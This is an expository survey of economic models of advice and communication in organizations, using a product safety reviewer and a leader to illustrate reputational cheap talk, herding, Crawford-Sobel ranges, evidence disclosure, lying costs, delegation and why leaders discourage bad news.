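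The reviewer's honesty also depends on when the leader judges him. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, finds that letting others see an expert's action, as distinct from its consequences, can make him ignore what he knows and act as an able expert would be expected to. In the sunflower model, the earlier wage depends only on the recommendation. If the leader could wait to judge the reviewer until a launched product had shown its quality, he would be honest when the probability of safety was between 0.59 and 0.81. Waiting would help most with products she moderately favours, but she would again have to be able to ignore a recommendation that she and other employers can see.

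Reviewers can avoid exposure without changing their recommendation. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, models an expert who can say "do it" or add a condition, such as "launch only if the error rate stays below 1%". The condition improves the decision if he is competent, but it also tests his competence. Suppose he has a 0.5 chance of being competent, and a competent expert's condition raises the chance of a correct decision from 0.5 to 0.9. If the conditional advice proves right, his reputation rises to 0.64, and if it proves wrong, it falls to 0.17. The simple advice leaves it at 0.5. An expert who will lose his job if his reputation falls below 0.5 may therefore leave out the condition, and his superior then gets advice that is right 50% of the time instead of 70%.

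### Reviewers who do not know how good they are

A new reviewer, or one working on an unfamiliar kind of product, may know no more about his own ability than the leader does. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert in this position who wants only to look well informed. He sees a signal and sends a message. An evaluator later learns the truth, regardless of what he said, and updates her opinion of him.

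In the simplest version there are two possible truths and two possible signals. The expert does best to name whichever truth he thinks more likely, because being right improves his reputation and being wrong harms it. He therefore reports his signal honestly only if it is strong enough to outweigh the prior. The test in the original example is right 80% of the time, so he reports its result honestly only if the prior probability of safety is between 0.2 and 0.8.

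The original example is outside that range. Even after a warning, "safe" is more likely to be correct, with a probability of 0.69, so a reviewer who wants to look accurate says "safe" whatever the test shows. The leader knows this, so she learns nothing from his report. A warning would have justified holding the product, because she should hold it if the risk is above 0.25, but he would report a danger only if the risk were above 0.5. The company loses the full 0.6 that an honest report was worth.

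*Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey, contrasts this breakdown with the one in Crawford and Sobel's model, where communication fails when the two sides' interests are too far apart. This breakdown occurs when the prior is too concentrated, even if the two sides have no conflict of interest over the decision. The outcome is less drastic in the sunflower model because talented reviewers know they are talented and keep reporting honestly, so the leader always learns something.

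The problem remains when signals can take many values. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that complete honesty is then impossible except in specially balanced cases. In their main examples, the expert leans towards what everyone expected, because an extreme report looks like it came from a poor source. Suppose the leader expects a danger score near zero and believes that good tests rarely give a 5. A reviewer whose test gives 5 will want to report a lower score. The leader then can't take his figures literally, and in equilibrium he conveys only broad categories, such as "worse than average".

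### Following a colleague

A reviewer may be afraid to contradict a colleague who spoke before him. In the model by Scharfstein and Stein, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Neither knows his own ability, and the labour market judges both by their decisions and the eventual profits. Able managers tend to receive the same informative signal, while weak ones receive noise, so two managers who disagree are more likely to be weak. If they agree and the investment fails, the market can suppose that both were able but were misled by the same signal. The later manager may therefore copy the earlier one even when his own signal points the other way.

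Scharfstein and Stein thought that this result required able managers' errors to be correlated. In a 2000 comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this correlation is usually unnecessary. Suppose two reviewers have independent tests that are right 80% of the time, and the prior probability of safety is 0.6. The first gets a clean result and honestly says "safe", which raises the probability to 0.86. The second gets a warning, which brings it back to 0.6. "Safe" is still more likely to be right, so he agrees with his colleague. If the leader had known both results, she would have held the product, because a 0.4 probability of harm is well above the 0.25 threshold for holding it.

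Herding requires correlation only when the prior is exactly 0.5. With that prior, the two results would have cancelled and left the second reviewer at 0.5, with no reason to prefer either answer. Scharfstein and Stein in effect assumed this case. Since the prior is almost never exactly 0.5, herding should be more common than their argument implied.

People who only want to make good decisions can also end up copying one another, as in the work of Bikhchandani and colleagues. But with only two reviewers, that process would have done no harm here, because the second would have combined the first's honest recommendation with his own result and advised holding. The second reviewer in our example agrees only because he cares about being right more often than not, while the company needs him to consider how serious an error would be.

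### Fear of looking biased

In Morris's model, the reviewer fears looking biased rather than incompetent. The leader thinks he probably shares her aims but might want every product held, whatever the evidence. Everyone knows the direction of the suspected bias. The reviewer's test is imperfect, he cannot prove what it showed, and the leader later learns whether the product was harmful.

Suppose she believes there is a 0.8 chance that he is unbiased, which is his reputation. Safe and harmful products are equally common, and his test is right 80% of the time. An unbiased reviewer reports honestly and a biased one always warns. If he says "safe", she knows he is unbiased. If he warns and the product turns out to be safe, his reputation falls to 0.44. If he warns and is proved right, it still falls, to 0.76, because a biased reviewer would have warned regardless, while an unbiased one would have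 missed the defect 20% of the time.

The unbiased reviewer in this model wants only good decisions, but he will also advise on later products, and a leader who thinks he is biased will discount that advice. If the later decisions matter enough, he withholds a warning now to keep his influence. This makes warnings look even more suspicious, which discourages them further. Morris proves that when later decisions are important enough relative to the current one, no reviewer conveys any information about the current one. The unbiased reviewer then cannot show that he is unbiased, because a biased reviewer has no reason to speak differently from him.

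In the model, concern for reputation is sure to silence a reviewer only when the current decision is minor compared with later ones. A warning about a severe danger is therefore less likely to be withheld than a series of warnings about small defects. The leader also benefits from watching for bias, because a biased reviewer may moderate his advice to look neutral and she learns whom to trust. These benefits can outweigh the loss of honest warnings.

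These assumptions suggest two remedies. If the reviewer can later prove what his test showed, concern for his reputation gives him a reason to report it truthfully. If the leader thinks the reviewer is as likely to want everything held as everything launched, a warning no longer marks him as biased, and honesty is again possible in the simple case of two signals. With more signals, advisers' reports tend to cluster in the middle.

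Unlike the argument for sunflower management, this one does not depend on what the leader believes about the product. If she suspects that her reviewer is too close to the product team, an honest reviewer will warn too often for the same reason. A leader who hears many warnings may have reviewers who are trying to show their independence.

### When defiance looks like talent

Contradiction can also improve a person's reputation. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, studies decision makers who can consult advisers and want to look able. They contradict the prior and their advisers too often, because an able decision maker has good information of her own and relies less on others, so going against common opinion suggests ability. Some refuse to consult anyone, even when advice is free, because a good decision made alone is more impressive. Advisers who care only about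 the outcome then distort their recommendations, since they expect the decision maker to go against their advice too often. In an earlier version, *Strategic Consultation in the Presence of Career Concerns* (2000), Levy notes that these results don't require the adviser and the decision maker to be competing for a job.

*Yes-Men and No-Men* (Kim and Ryu, 2003) models both obedience and disobedience by a person whose instructions conflict with his own evidence. The instructions are themselves informative, which is a reason to obey. But if only he knows how accurate his evidence is, disobeying can persuade others that his evidence must be very accurate. Kim and Ryu show that disobedience can signal high ability in equilibrium, so the same organisation may contain both yes-men and "no-men".

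*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) describes a slant towards the receiver's prior as the common theme of research on reputation and advice. It cites Levy's work and Prendergast and Stole's 1996 model of fast learners as exceptions, in which people distort away from that prior.

Competition can add a further reason to disagree. *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2023) studies two experts who care how they compare with each other. Suppose the leader thinks one has a 0.9 chance of being first-rate and the other 0.1, and that ordinary experts are right 70% of the time. If the experts agree and she never learns the truth, she revises her estimates to 0.92 and 0.14. If they disagree, she revises them to 0.86 and 0.01. Disagreement lowers both estimates, but it lowers the weaker expert's more, so the gap is 0.85 instead of 0.78. The stronger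 expert may therefore contradict his own evidence just to differ from the weaker one. This happens only when their reputations differ enough and the truth is unlikely to come out, so caring about the comparison has no effect between equals.

### What decides between agreement and defiance

A common explanation is that people conform when they don't know how able they are and defy when they do. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez find that the literature mostly follows this pattern, but they list exceptions in both directions. The sunflower model is another exception, since its less talented reviewers conform even though they know their own ability.

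Even with the same prior and the same tests, how "hold" affects a reviewer's reputation also depends on what the leader expects a weak reviewer to do with a warning. Suppose again that she is 90% sure the product is safe. If she expects weak reviewers to pass on every warning they get, most warnings will come from their mistakes, and saying "hold" lowers a reviewer's reputation to 0.21. If she expects them to weigh the warning against the prior and give the more likely answer, they will always say "launch", because even after a warning they think there is a 75% chance that the product is safe. Only a talented reviewer would then say "hold", so saying it raises his reputation to 1.

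Ottaviani and Sørensen find a similar reversal for experts who know their own ability. If the evaluator treats a report as a raw signal, experts shade it towards the expected value, though abler experts do so less. If she treats it as a considered estimate, they exaggerate. In the danger-score example, a reviewer whose test has an error variance of 1 should turn a result of 2 into an estimate of 1, while one whose test has an error variance of 0.25 should turn it into 1.6. A bolder estimate therefore suggests a better test, so the weaker reviewer is tempted to write 1.6 as well. The same person may therefore be too cautious when asked for "your test result" and exaggerate when asked for "your overall judgement".

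Whether a less talented reviewer's behaviour counts as agreement or defiance also depends on the benchmark. Suppose the leader in the sunflower model is 95% sure of the product. A less talented reviewer who gets a warning puts the probability of harm at 0.14, so his best advice would be to launch. In equilibrium he still says "hold" after 19% of warnings, because holding looks impressive when few less talented reviewers dare to do it. He is a yes-man compared with someone who reports every warning, but he contradicts the leader more often than someone who gives the best advice he can.

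The table sets out when each mechanism is likely to matter.

| Model | Conditions | Effect on advice |
|---|---|---|
| Boot and colleagues | The leader has a strong opinion, reviewers know their ability, and held products reveal nothing | Weaker reviewers lean towards her opinion |
| Ottaviani and Sørensen | Reviewers do not know their ability and the truth comes out | Everyone leans towards the expected answer |
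| Scharfstein and Stein | Reviewers speak in turn | Later speakers copy earlier ones |
| Morris | The leader suspects a bias in a known direction | Unbiased reviewers lean the other way |
| Levy; Kim and Ryu | People know how good their information is and act on their own judgement | They contradict others to look able |
| Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez | Reviewers of unequal standing compete and the truth may stay hidden | The stronger one contradicts the weaker |

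Several of these conditions can hold at once. A junior reviewer who does not yet know his ability may agree with the leader in order to look accurate, while a senior reviewer in the same meeting objects in order to look independent. The leader can learn little from that objection about what the junior reviewer found, though she might take it as proof that her staff feel free to disagree.

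## How much can a subordinate say when interests differ?

Suppose the reviewer has a fixed salary, no hope of promotion and no reputation to protect. He may still be unable to convey what he knows to the leader if he wants her to be more cautious than she wants to be. She expects him to exaggerate, so she discounts his warnings, including the accurate ones. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much information cheap talk can convey when the adviser knows the truth.

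### Reporting a range

Their model is easiest to follow when the decision is a matter of degree. Suppose the leader must choose how long to test a product before launch, from 0 to 1 year. Her best length, t, depends on how risky the product is. The reviewer knows t, but she knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If she chooses length a, she loses (a − t)² and he loses (a − t − b)², where b is his bias. He therefore always wants testing to last b years longer than is best for her. With b = 0.05, he wants about two and a half extra weeks.

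If she took his figures literally, he would add 0.05 to each. If she allowed for this by subtracting 0.05, he would add 0.1, and so on. So no exact figure is credible, but he can credibly name a range if the ranges are wide enough that moving up to the next one would give him more delay than he wants.

Say he tells her which of N ranges contains t. Her best choice is the midpoint of that range. Now take a case where t falls exactly on a boundary, tₙ, between two ranges. He must be indifferent between naming the lower range and the upper one, because otherwise he would name the wrong range when t was slightly to one side. His ideal delay, tₙ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

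tₙ + b = ½[(tₙ₋₁ + tₙ)/2 + (tₙ + tₙ₊₁)/2].

Rearranging this gives

tₙ₊₁ − tₙ = (tₙ − tₙ₋₁) + 4b,

so each range is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has length w, the N ranges fill the whole scale when

Nw + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since w must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. With b = 0.05, this expression equals 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the subordinate can send at most three. The three messages cover ranges of length 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533.

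| Message | What it means | Delay she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| "Short" | t is between 0 and 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Medium" | t is between 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "Long" | t is between 0.467 and 1 | 0.733 |

If t is 0.1, for example, he would like a delay of 0.15. Saying "short" would get him 0.067 and saying "medium" would get him 0.3, which is further from what he wants, so he tells the truth. Once b reaches 0.25, not even two messages can work, and he can convey nothing.

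*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) shows that every equilibrium of the model divides the scale into ranges like this. The original proof that such equilibria exist contained mistakes. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected them in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* without changing the theorem.

The ranges are narrow at the bottom and wide at the top because the reviewer wants longer delays. When he says a product needs little testing, he is speaking against his bias and can be fairly precise. When he says it needs a lot, she can't tell whether he means six months or twelve. A cautious reviewer is therefore least informative about the most dangerous products. A second adviser with the opposite bias might help her narrow the range.

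### What the bias costs

The leader loses information but is not fooled. Her delays average 0.5, the same as t, so the reviewer's bias gains him no extra delay overall. Her expected squared error is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if she had no advice and zero if he told her t exactly.

The reviewer is also worse off. If he had to report t exactly, she would always choose t and he would lose b², or 0.0025, whereas in equilibrium he loses 0.0184. Before learning t, he would prefer to commit to reporting it exactly, but once he knows t, he would rather overstate it a little.

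With b = 0.05, there are also equilibria with two messages and with one message (babbling). Both people prefer the three-message equilibrium, and Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to expect the most informative one. Wolitzky describes a later argument for this by Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Sobel. A reviewer who wants longer delays should be believed if he admits that a product needs none, so an equilibrium is doubtful if he would gain from that admission. When t = 0, he wants a delay of 0.05. Babbling gives a delay of 0.5 and the two-message equilibrium gives 0.2, so in both he would rather admit the truth and get zero. The three-message equilibrium gives 0.067, which he prefers to zero because it is closer to 0.05.

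Full honesty is possible if the truth can take only a few well-separated values. Suppose the right delay is always 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on which of four known defects the product has. With b = 0.05, overstating the delay by one step would take the reviewer 0.2 past his ideal, whereas the truth leaves him only 0.05 short, so he tells the truth. In Wolitzky's example with these four values, b is 3/16 and the reviewer would overstate, because that brings him within 1/16 of his ideal. Limiting reports to four values does not have the same effect if the right delay can lie anywhere between them.

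An adviser's bias also affects what he chooses to find out. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, adds a cost of gathering information to Crawford and Sobel's model and finds that the adviser then passes on everything he learns. This is probably because the leader makes the decision, so he has no use for details he cannot credibly report to her. If she searched his files for withheld results, she would then find none, even though his bias has left her poorly informed.

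### Launch or hold

A leader who must either launch or hold cannot partly follow the reviewer's advice, as she could by shortening a delay. Suppose the reviewer learns the probability of harm, p, and before he reports, she thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. He shares the company's launch threshold of 0.25, so he wants to hold whenever p is above 0.25. Her threshold is higher because she bears only part of the loss.

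If he says "hold" whenever p is above 0.25, she learns from the message that p lies between 0.25 and 1, with an average of 0.625. The expected value of launching depends only on this average, so she holds if her threshold is below 0.625. A leader who bears 10 of the company's loss of 30 has a threshold of 0.5 and holds, while one who bears only 4.3 has a threshold of 0.7 and launches anyway. When he says "launch", p averages 0.125 and either leader launches.

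The leader who obeys knows that "hold" means p is above 0.25, but she still holds more often than she would like. If she knew p, she would launch whenever it was below 0.5. She cannot tell products between 0.25 and 0.5 from the worse ones, so she holds 75% of products instead of 50%. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9 Cheap Talk*, draws the general lesson that an adviser can shift a decision when the choices are constrained, but not when the decision maker can choose any value. Here the shift benefits the company, because the product launches only when p is below the company's threshold.

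The leader with a threshold of 0.7 gets no benefit from the advice. For 30% of products, p is above 0.7, so she and the reviewer would both want to hold, yet she launches them all.

He might try to persuade her with a stronger message, such as "definitely hold", reserved for products with a p above 0.7. If she believed it, she would hold, so he would also send it for a product with a p of 0.3, which he wants to hold too. He would soon be using it for everything above 0.25, and it would mean no more than "hold" did. The leader with a threshold of 0.5 would hold after either message, so the stronger one adds nothing for her. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, prove that when an uninformed leader has only two choices, two messages can achieve everything a longer list can.

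More cautious reviewers are less persuasive. If the reviewer's threshold is c, p averages (1 + c)/2 when he says "hold". This average is 0.625 when c is 0.25, but only 0.55 when c is 0.1, because he then says "hold" about many fairly safe products. To persuade a leader with a threshold of 0.7, he needs a threshold of at least 0.4.

Garfagnini and colleagues study the reverse case, where the adviser is too keen to accept projects, like a loan officer whose pay depends on completing loans. They find that an adviser who is too biased to persuade anyone would gain by committing in advance to a smaller bias, just small enough for the leader to follow him. Here the reviewer would promise to say "hold" only when p is above 0.4. He would let through some products he thinks too dangerous but stop the most dangerous ones. With G = 10 and B = 30, the company's expected payoff would rise from −10, when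 every product launches, to 0.8. The promise might be credible if a rule set before testing specified which results lead to "hold" and someone else could check that he follows it.

This reviewer has difficulty persuading the leader only when she would launch without his advice. If her threshold is 0.45, she holds without advice, since p averages 0.5. She then believes him when he says "launch", because a reviewer who dislikes launching would not say it about a dangerous product.

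Emphasis can also be credible if the leader has evidence of her own and neither she nor the reviewer is certain. A strong "hold" might then change her decision even after a reassuring test, while a mild one changes it only when her test was inconclusive. A reviewer with a weak warning has no reason to exaggerate, because the strong message would make a difference only when her test was reassuring, and if he knew that result, he would want to launch too. Garfagnini and colleagues find that advice with several levels of emphasis is better for such a leader than handing the reviewer the decision in doubtful cases. They also find that advice is better for her than a vote in which a project needs the consent of both.

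### Recommending what already looks good

An adviser who can't credibly say how good an option is may still credibly say which of two is better. Wolitzky gives an example from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and doesn't care which one the buyer takes, so the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. If the value of each good, and of buying nothing, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, telling the buyer which good is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

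The goods in this example look alike until the seller speaks. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) examines options that look different from the start. Suppose the reviewer has found a defect that the engineers could fix with a patch or a filter. The leader can also launch the product unrepaired, which is worth 5.25 to her and nothing to the reviewer. Each remedy is worth the same to both of them, but only the reviewer knows how much. The patch is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and the filter is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6.

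If he always recommended the better remedy, he would choose the patch when it was worth 7 and the filter when the patch was worth 1. She would accept a recommended patch, but she would reject a recommended filter, which would be worth 5 on average, and launch unrepaired. The filter is the better prospect before he speaks, with an average value of 5 against 4 for the patch, but her decision depends on how good each remedy looks once he has recommended it.

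In equilibrium he panders, leaning towards the remedy she is readier to accept. When the patch is worth 1 and the filter 4, he recommends the patch 40% of the time, though both of them would be better off with the filter. Because he recommends the filter less often when it is worth only 4, a recommended filter is worth 5.25 on average, which is just enough for her to consider it. She always accepts the patch and accepts the filter a quarter of the time. This makes him indifferent between recommending the two when the patch is worth 1 and the filter 4, because a certain 1 is as good as a one-in-four chance of 4.

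The superior's expected payoff is 5.7. It would be 6 if her alternative, launching unrepaired, were worth only 5 to her, because the subordinate could recommend the better remedy every time and she would accept it. A better alternative leaves her worse off because it makes him pander more. When the alternative is worth more than 5.5, she accepts no recommendation.

Pandering is the closest these models come to yes-man behaviour, since the adviser recommends what his superior is already inclined to accept. He does so because he would rather get a poor remedy than none, not because he is guessing her private opinion, as in Prendergast's model, or trying to look able. She would do better to let him choose the remedy, which would give her 6. She would do better still, at about 6.1, if she could commit to always accepting the patch and accepting the filter a quarter of the time, because he would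 then have no need to pander. In the more general model of Che and colleagues, even the best such rule leaves some pandering.

### Evidence the leader can check

The outcome changes if the reviewer has hard information, such as a test log that proves the value of p. When p is above 0.7, he shows the log to the leader whose threshold is 0.7, and she holds the product. This prevents the launch of the 30% of products that she launched without proof but would have held if she had known p.

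But hard information helps her make the decision she prefers, which may not be best for the company. The leader with a threshold of 0.5 used to hold every product above 0.25. If she now ignores any "hold" that comes without proof, she will launch the products between 0.25 and 0.5, and the company's expected payoff will fall from 1.25 to 0.

She can also learn from what he does not show her. A reviewer might want the product to look as safe as possible, perhaps because he will manage it after launch. His tests give it a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and he can show or withhold the score. If she assumed that a withheld score was average, or 50, he would show anything above 50. The withheld scores would then average 25, and once she assumed that, he would show anything above 25. The same reasoning repeats until he withholds only a score of zero.

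*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) illustrates this argument, which Grossman made separately, with a salesman and a buyer. The buyer takes silence to mean the worst possible news. She also assumes the worst about vague claims, so she takes "meets or exceeds the standard" to mean that the product just meets it. The receiver always assumes the facts least favorable to the sender's case. If the reviewer wants the product held, the leader takes his silence to mean that it is safe.

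Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. Suppose the reviewer who favours the launch has 20 test scores and the leader will look at three. He shows her the best three, say 90, 85 and 80. She correctly infers that he chose the highest scores and that none of the others is above 80, but the short summary doesn't tell her what the other 17 are.

This reasoning requires her to know that he has a result. If he may have found nothing, she cannot be sure that his silence means a bad score, so he can withhold one. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, uses this idea to explain why managers keep some news from shareholders even when releasing it would not harm the business.

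Suppose there is a probability q that the reviewer has a score. He withholds it if it falls below some cutoff, which must equal the average score that she infers from silence. With scores measured from 0 to 1, the cutoff x therefore satisfies

x = [(1 − q)/2 + qx²/2] / [(1 − q) + qx].

When q is 0.75, x is 1/3, so he hides any score below 33 out of 100. Half of the silent reviewers have found nothing and half are hiding a low score, and she cannot tell them apart. When q is 0.99, he hides only scores below about 9.

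In a later model, presented in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye finds that a firm withholds less when investors are more likely to know whether it has received information. The leader could likewise ask for each test to be entered in a register when it begins. The register need not contain results, because a registered test with no published score would be enough to make the leader suspicious.

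### When lying is costly

Most reports fall between cheap talk and hard information. An auditor might catch a false figure, falsifying records takes work, and many people dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) represents these deterrents by adding a penalty for lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. When the reviewer claims that the right delay is r although he knows it is t, his payoff falls by k(r − t)², where k measures how heavily lies are penalized.

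Let b = 0.25, so that talk would convey nothing if misstatements carried no penalty, and let k = 0.25. A misstatement then hurts the subordinate a quarter as much as an equally large error in the delay. In equilibrium he overstates almost every figure. If the right delay is 0.1, or about five weeks, he claims 0.48, or nearly six months. The leader knows how much he exaggerates and correctly infers that the right delay is about five weeks.

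Lying harms the subordinate and deceives nobody, but telling the truth would harm him more. His superior expects inflated claims, so she would take an honest report of 0.1 to mean that the product needed about two days. Exaggeration becomes normal in reports, and a newcomer who speaks plainly will seem to be saying that there is almost no problem.

The arrangement fails near the top of the scale because claims cannot exceed a full year. If t is above about 0.275, he claims 1 regardless of its exact value, and she chooses a delay of about 0.64. Her expected squared error is 0.032, well below the 0.083 she would have if he could lie without penalty. As the penalty for lying grows, his claims approach the truth and he makes the maximum claim for fewer products. This may partly explain why, as Kartik notes, people in laboratory experiments often reveal more than cheap-talk models predict.

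### Handing over the decision

The leader could avoid the communication problem by letting the reviewer decide. In the delay example, the reviewer would choose t + b every time, so the leader's loss would be b². Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that she should prefer delegating to asking for advice unless their conflict is large relative to her uncertainty. The table compares her expected squared errors when the reviewer faces no penalty for what he reports.

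| Bias b | Most messages possible | Error with advice | Error with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0729 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

Delegation is better whenever cheap talk conveys anything, and even for biases slightly above 0.25. When he decides, a small bias does her little harm because his choice is always close to her ideal. When he only advises, the same bias forces him to speak in broad ranges. But delegation works only if she truly gives up control. If he orders a delay of 0.35 and she knows that b is 0.05, she can infer that 0.3 would suit her and will be tempted to overrule him. He would expect this, so his orders would become cheap talk again.

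Penalties for lying weaken the case for delegation. With b = 0.25 and k = 0.25, the superior's error is 0.032 with advice and 0.0625 with delegation. Kartik's calculations show that advice is better than delegation at every level of bias once k is at least 0.25.

Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually hurts the leader unless the conflict is extreme, and that she sometimes does best to delegate to an intermediary. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes the result on vetoes. In its model, a veto is better at any level of conflict where communication is possible, provided that the veto leads the subordinate to drop poor proposals he would otherwise carry out and that such proposals are common enough.

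Whether a superior delegates a decision or asks for advice also affects what the expert learns. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert who will make the decision himself investigates only what he would like to do. If he has to advise someone who discounts advice based on such one-sided research, he may gather information that is equally useful to both of them.

The leader can also give up part of her control. *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso 2009) studies a leader who hands one of two activities to her subordinate and keeps the other. If the activities are complementary, meaning that doing more of one makes the other more valuable, the subordinate tells her more about the one she keeps. A wide launch and a large emergency team might be complementary, so letting the reviewer decide the size of the team could get her better advice about the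 launch. If the activities are substitutes, sharing control makes his advice worse.

Garfagnini and colleagues prove that, in the choice between launching and holding, delegation leads to the same decisions as advice that the leader already follows, so it has no advantage. The table compares delegation and advice for the reviewer with a threshold of 0.25. It also includes the case in which the leader holds only if the reviewer proves that p is above her own threshold.

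| Leader's threshold | Arrangement | Product launches if p is | Leader's expected payoff | Company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Advice | Below 0.25 | 1.9 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | Proof | Below 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Delegation | Below 0.25 | 1.9 | 1.25 |
| 0.7 | Advice | Any value | 2.9 | −10 |
| 0.7 | Proof | Below 0.7 | 3.5 | −2.8 |
| 0.7 | Delegation | Below 0.25 | 2.1 | 1.25 |

The leader with a threshold of 0.7 would rather ignore the reviewer than let him decide, even though the company would gain 11.25 on average if he decided. A board that wants the reviewer to decide therefore has to take the decision away from the leader.

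## Why do leaders and middle managers discourage bad news?

The bosses of real yes-men announce their opinions and, as Hanson adds in *Why Yes Men*, also let their staff compare notes, so they must want something other than independent evidence.

### Boards that judge a leader by agreement

Hanson argues that most bosses have bosses of their own, who judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Suppose the board compares the leader's danger estimate with the reviewer's test result. It thinks she is equally likely to be a good judge, whose estimates have an error variance of 1, or a poor one, with an error variance of 4. The test's error variance is 1, as before. If the two figures match, the board's probability that she is a good judge rises from 0.5 to 0.61. If they differ by 3, it falls to 0.29. She can avoid this drop by telling the reviewer her estimate and letting him know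 that she expects him to report the same figure.

A board that knows leaders do this will learn nothing from agreement, and its estimate will stay at 0.5. But any leader who stops risks having her reviewer disagree with her, which the board would hold against her. Hanson's explanation therefore holds even if the board is not naive. He adds that higher bosses may prefer not to look too closely at the person below them, since they hired or promoted that person, and that a boss will want to appear to welcome dissent while quietly suppressing it.

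Hanson offers no data. *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, 2001) cites a 1979 survey of complaint procedures in which higher levels almost always upheld the manager's decision. This fits Hanson's claim that higher bosses avoid exposing the people below them. It fits the rest of his answer less well, because a dissenting subordinate does a manager little harm if higher bosses side with the manager anyway. Higher bosses may also be protecting managers' authority to maintain discipline.

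Hanson also suggests that bosses announce their opinions to show dominance. Studying owners who run their own firms would help separate the two explanations, because these owners have no boss to impress but may still want to show who is in charge.

### Vision and motivation

A leader can also gain by openly favouring one course of action. Rotemberg and Saloner (2000), in *Visionaries, Managers, and Strategic Direction*, study a firm that can reward employees for their ideas only when it implements them. If the chief executive is known to favour certain projects, employees working on those projects try harder because they expect the projects to go ahead.

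In a related model, *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision* (Van den Steen, 2001) treats a leader's vision as a very strong belief about what the firm should do. Suppose engineers can plan either a quick launch or a slow rebuild, and only one will prove right. A successful plan earns 1, split equally between the engineer and the firm. The plan's cost to the firm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the leader approves the plan when the firm's expected share exceeds that cost.

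A leader who is 60% sure that a quick launch is right approves 30% of the plans for one. A leader who is 90% sure approves 45%, so engineers working on a quick launch have 50% more to gain from coming up with a plan. An engineer who is 70% sure that the rebuild is right will work on it under the first leader but switch to the quick launch under the second, because she approves only 5% of rebuild plans. An engineer who is 95% sure of the rebuild will work on it under either leader, but has only a quarter as much to gain under the second.

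People who disagree with the leader tend to leave, and the firm attracts people who share her beliefs. She then hears little disagreement even if nobody distorts a report. Van den Steen finds that a board should usually pick a leader with stronger beliefs than its own, though the benefit shrinks as uncertainty about the market falls. Both the best and the worst firms will tend to have visionary leaders, so anyone who studies only successful firms will overestimate how much vision helps.

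These models better explain why a leader might disregard a warning than why she would suppress one. Bénabou (2013) points out in *Groupthink* that the manager in Rotemberg and Saloner's model never wants workers to report anything but the truth. Profits may even rise if impartial middle managers choose which projects to investigate. A visionary leader has a reason to discourage warnings only if hearing them would weaken the commitment that motivates her staff.

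### Admitting a mistake

Changing course can reveal that the leader originally chose badly. Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut used this idea in 1989 to explain why managers persist with failing projects. Similarly, managers in Prendergast and Stole's model want to look like fast learners, but a late change of mind shows that they misjudged things earlier.

Suppose the leader chose the product herself. Good leaders choose a harmful product 5% of the time and poor ones 15%, and neither she nor the board knows which kind she is. She is equally likely to be good or poor, so the prior probability of harm is again 0.1. The reviewer privately tells her that the usual test gave a warning. If she holds back the product, the board infers that there was a warning and lowers its probability that she is a good leader from 0.5 to 0.44. If she launches it, the board assumes that the test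 was clean and raises that probability to 0.52.

Later, a safe launch would raise her reputation to 0.53 and a harmful one would lower it to 0.25. She knows about the warning and puts the probability of harm at 0.31, so her expected reputation is 0.44, the same as she would have had by holding. Hiding the warning only postpones the loss, but that may be enough for a leader who hopes for promotion before the product's faults appear.

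If the board had also seen the warning, her reputation would fall to 0.44 whether or not she launched, so she would have no reputational reason to launch. She therefore has a motive to keep warnings out of writing, or to let the reviewer know she would rather not receive them.

### Keeping up a team's effort

Doubt can discourage the people who must do the work. *Decision Making and Implementation in Teams* (Blanes i Vidal and Möller, 2008) models colleagues who choose a project together and then decide how hard to work on it. Any of them may find proof that the favoured project is the wrong one.

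Suppose two colleagues are 90% sure that their original design is sound. Each unit of effort on it produces 3 if it is sound and 1.7 if it is flawed, in which case a unit of effort on a redesign would produce 2. Each colleague's payoff is half the total proceeds minus half the square of his own effort, so each puts in effort equal to half the productivity he expects.

Suppose one of two teammates finds proof of a flaw in the original design. If he shows it, they switch to the redesign and each gets a payoff of 1.5. If he hides it, and his colleague assumes he would have reported any problem, she keeps working hard on the original design. He works less because he knows about the flaw, and gets 1.58. She gets only 0.91, so the team as a whole is worse off. Blanes i Vidal and Möller find that this distortion grows with the size of the team and that members with a larger share of the proceeds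 have less reason to hide evidence.

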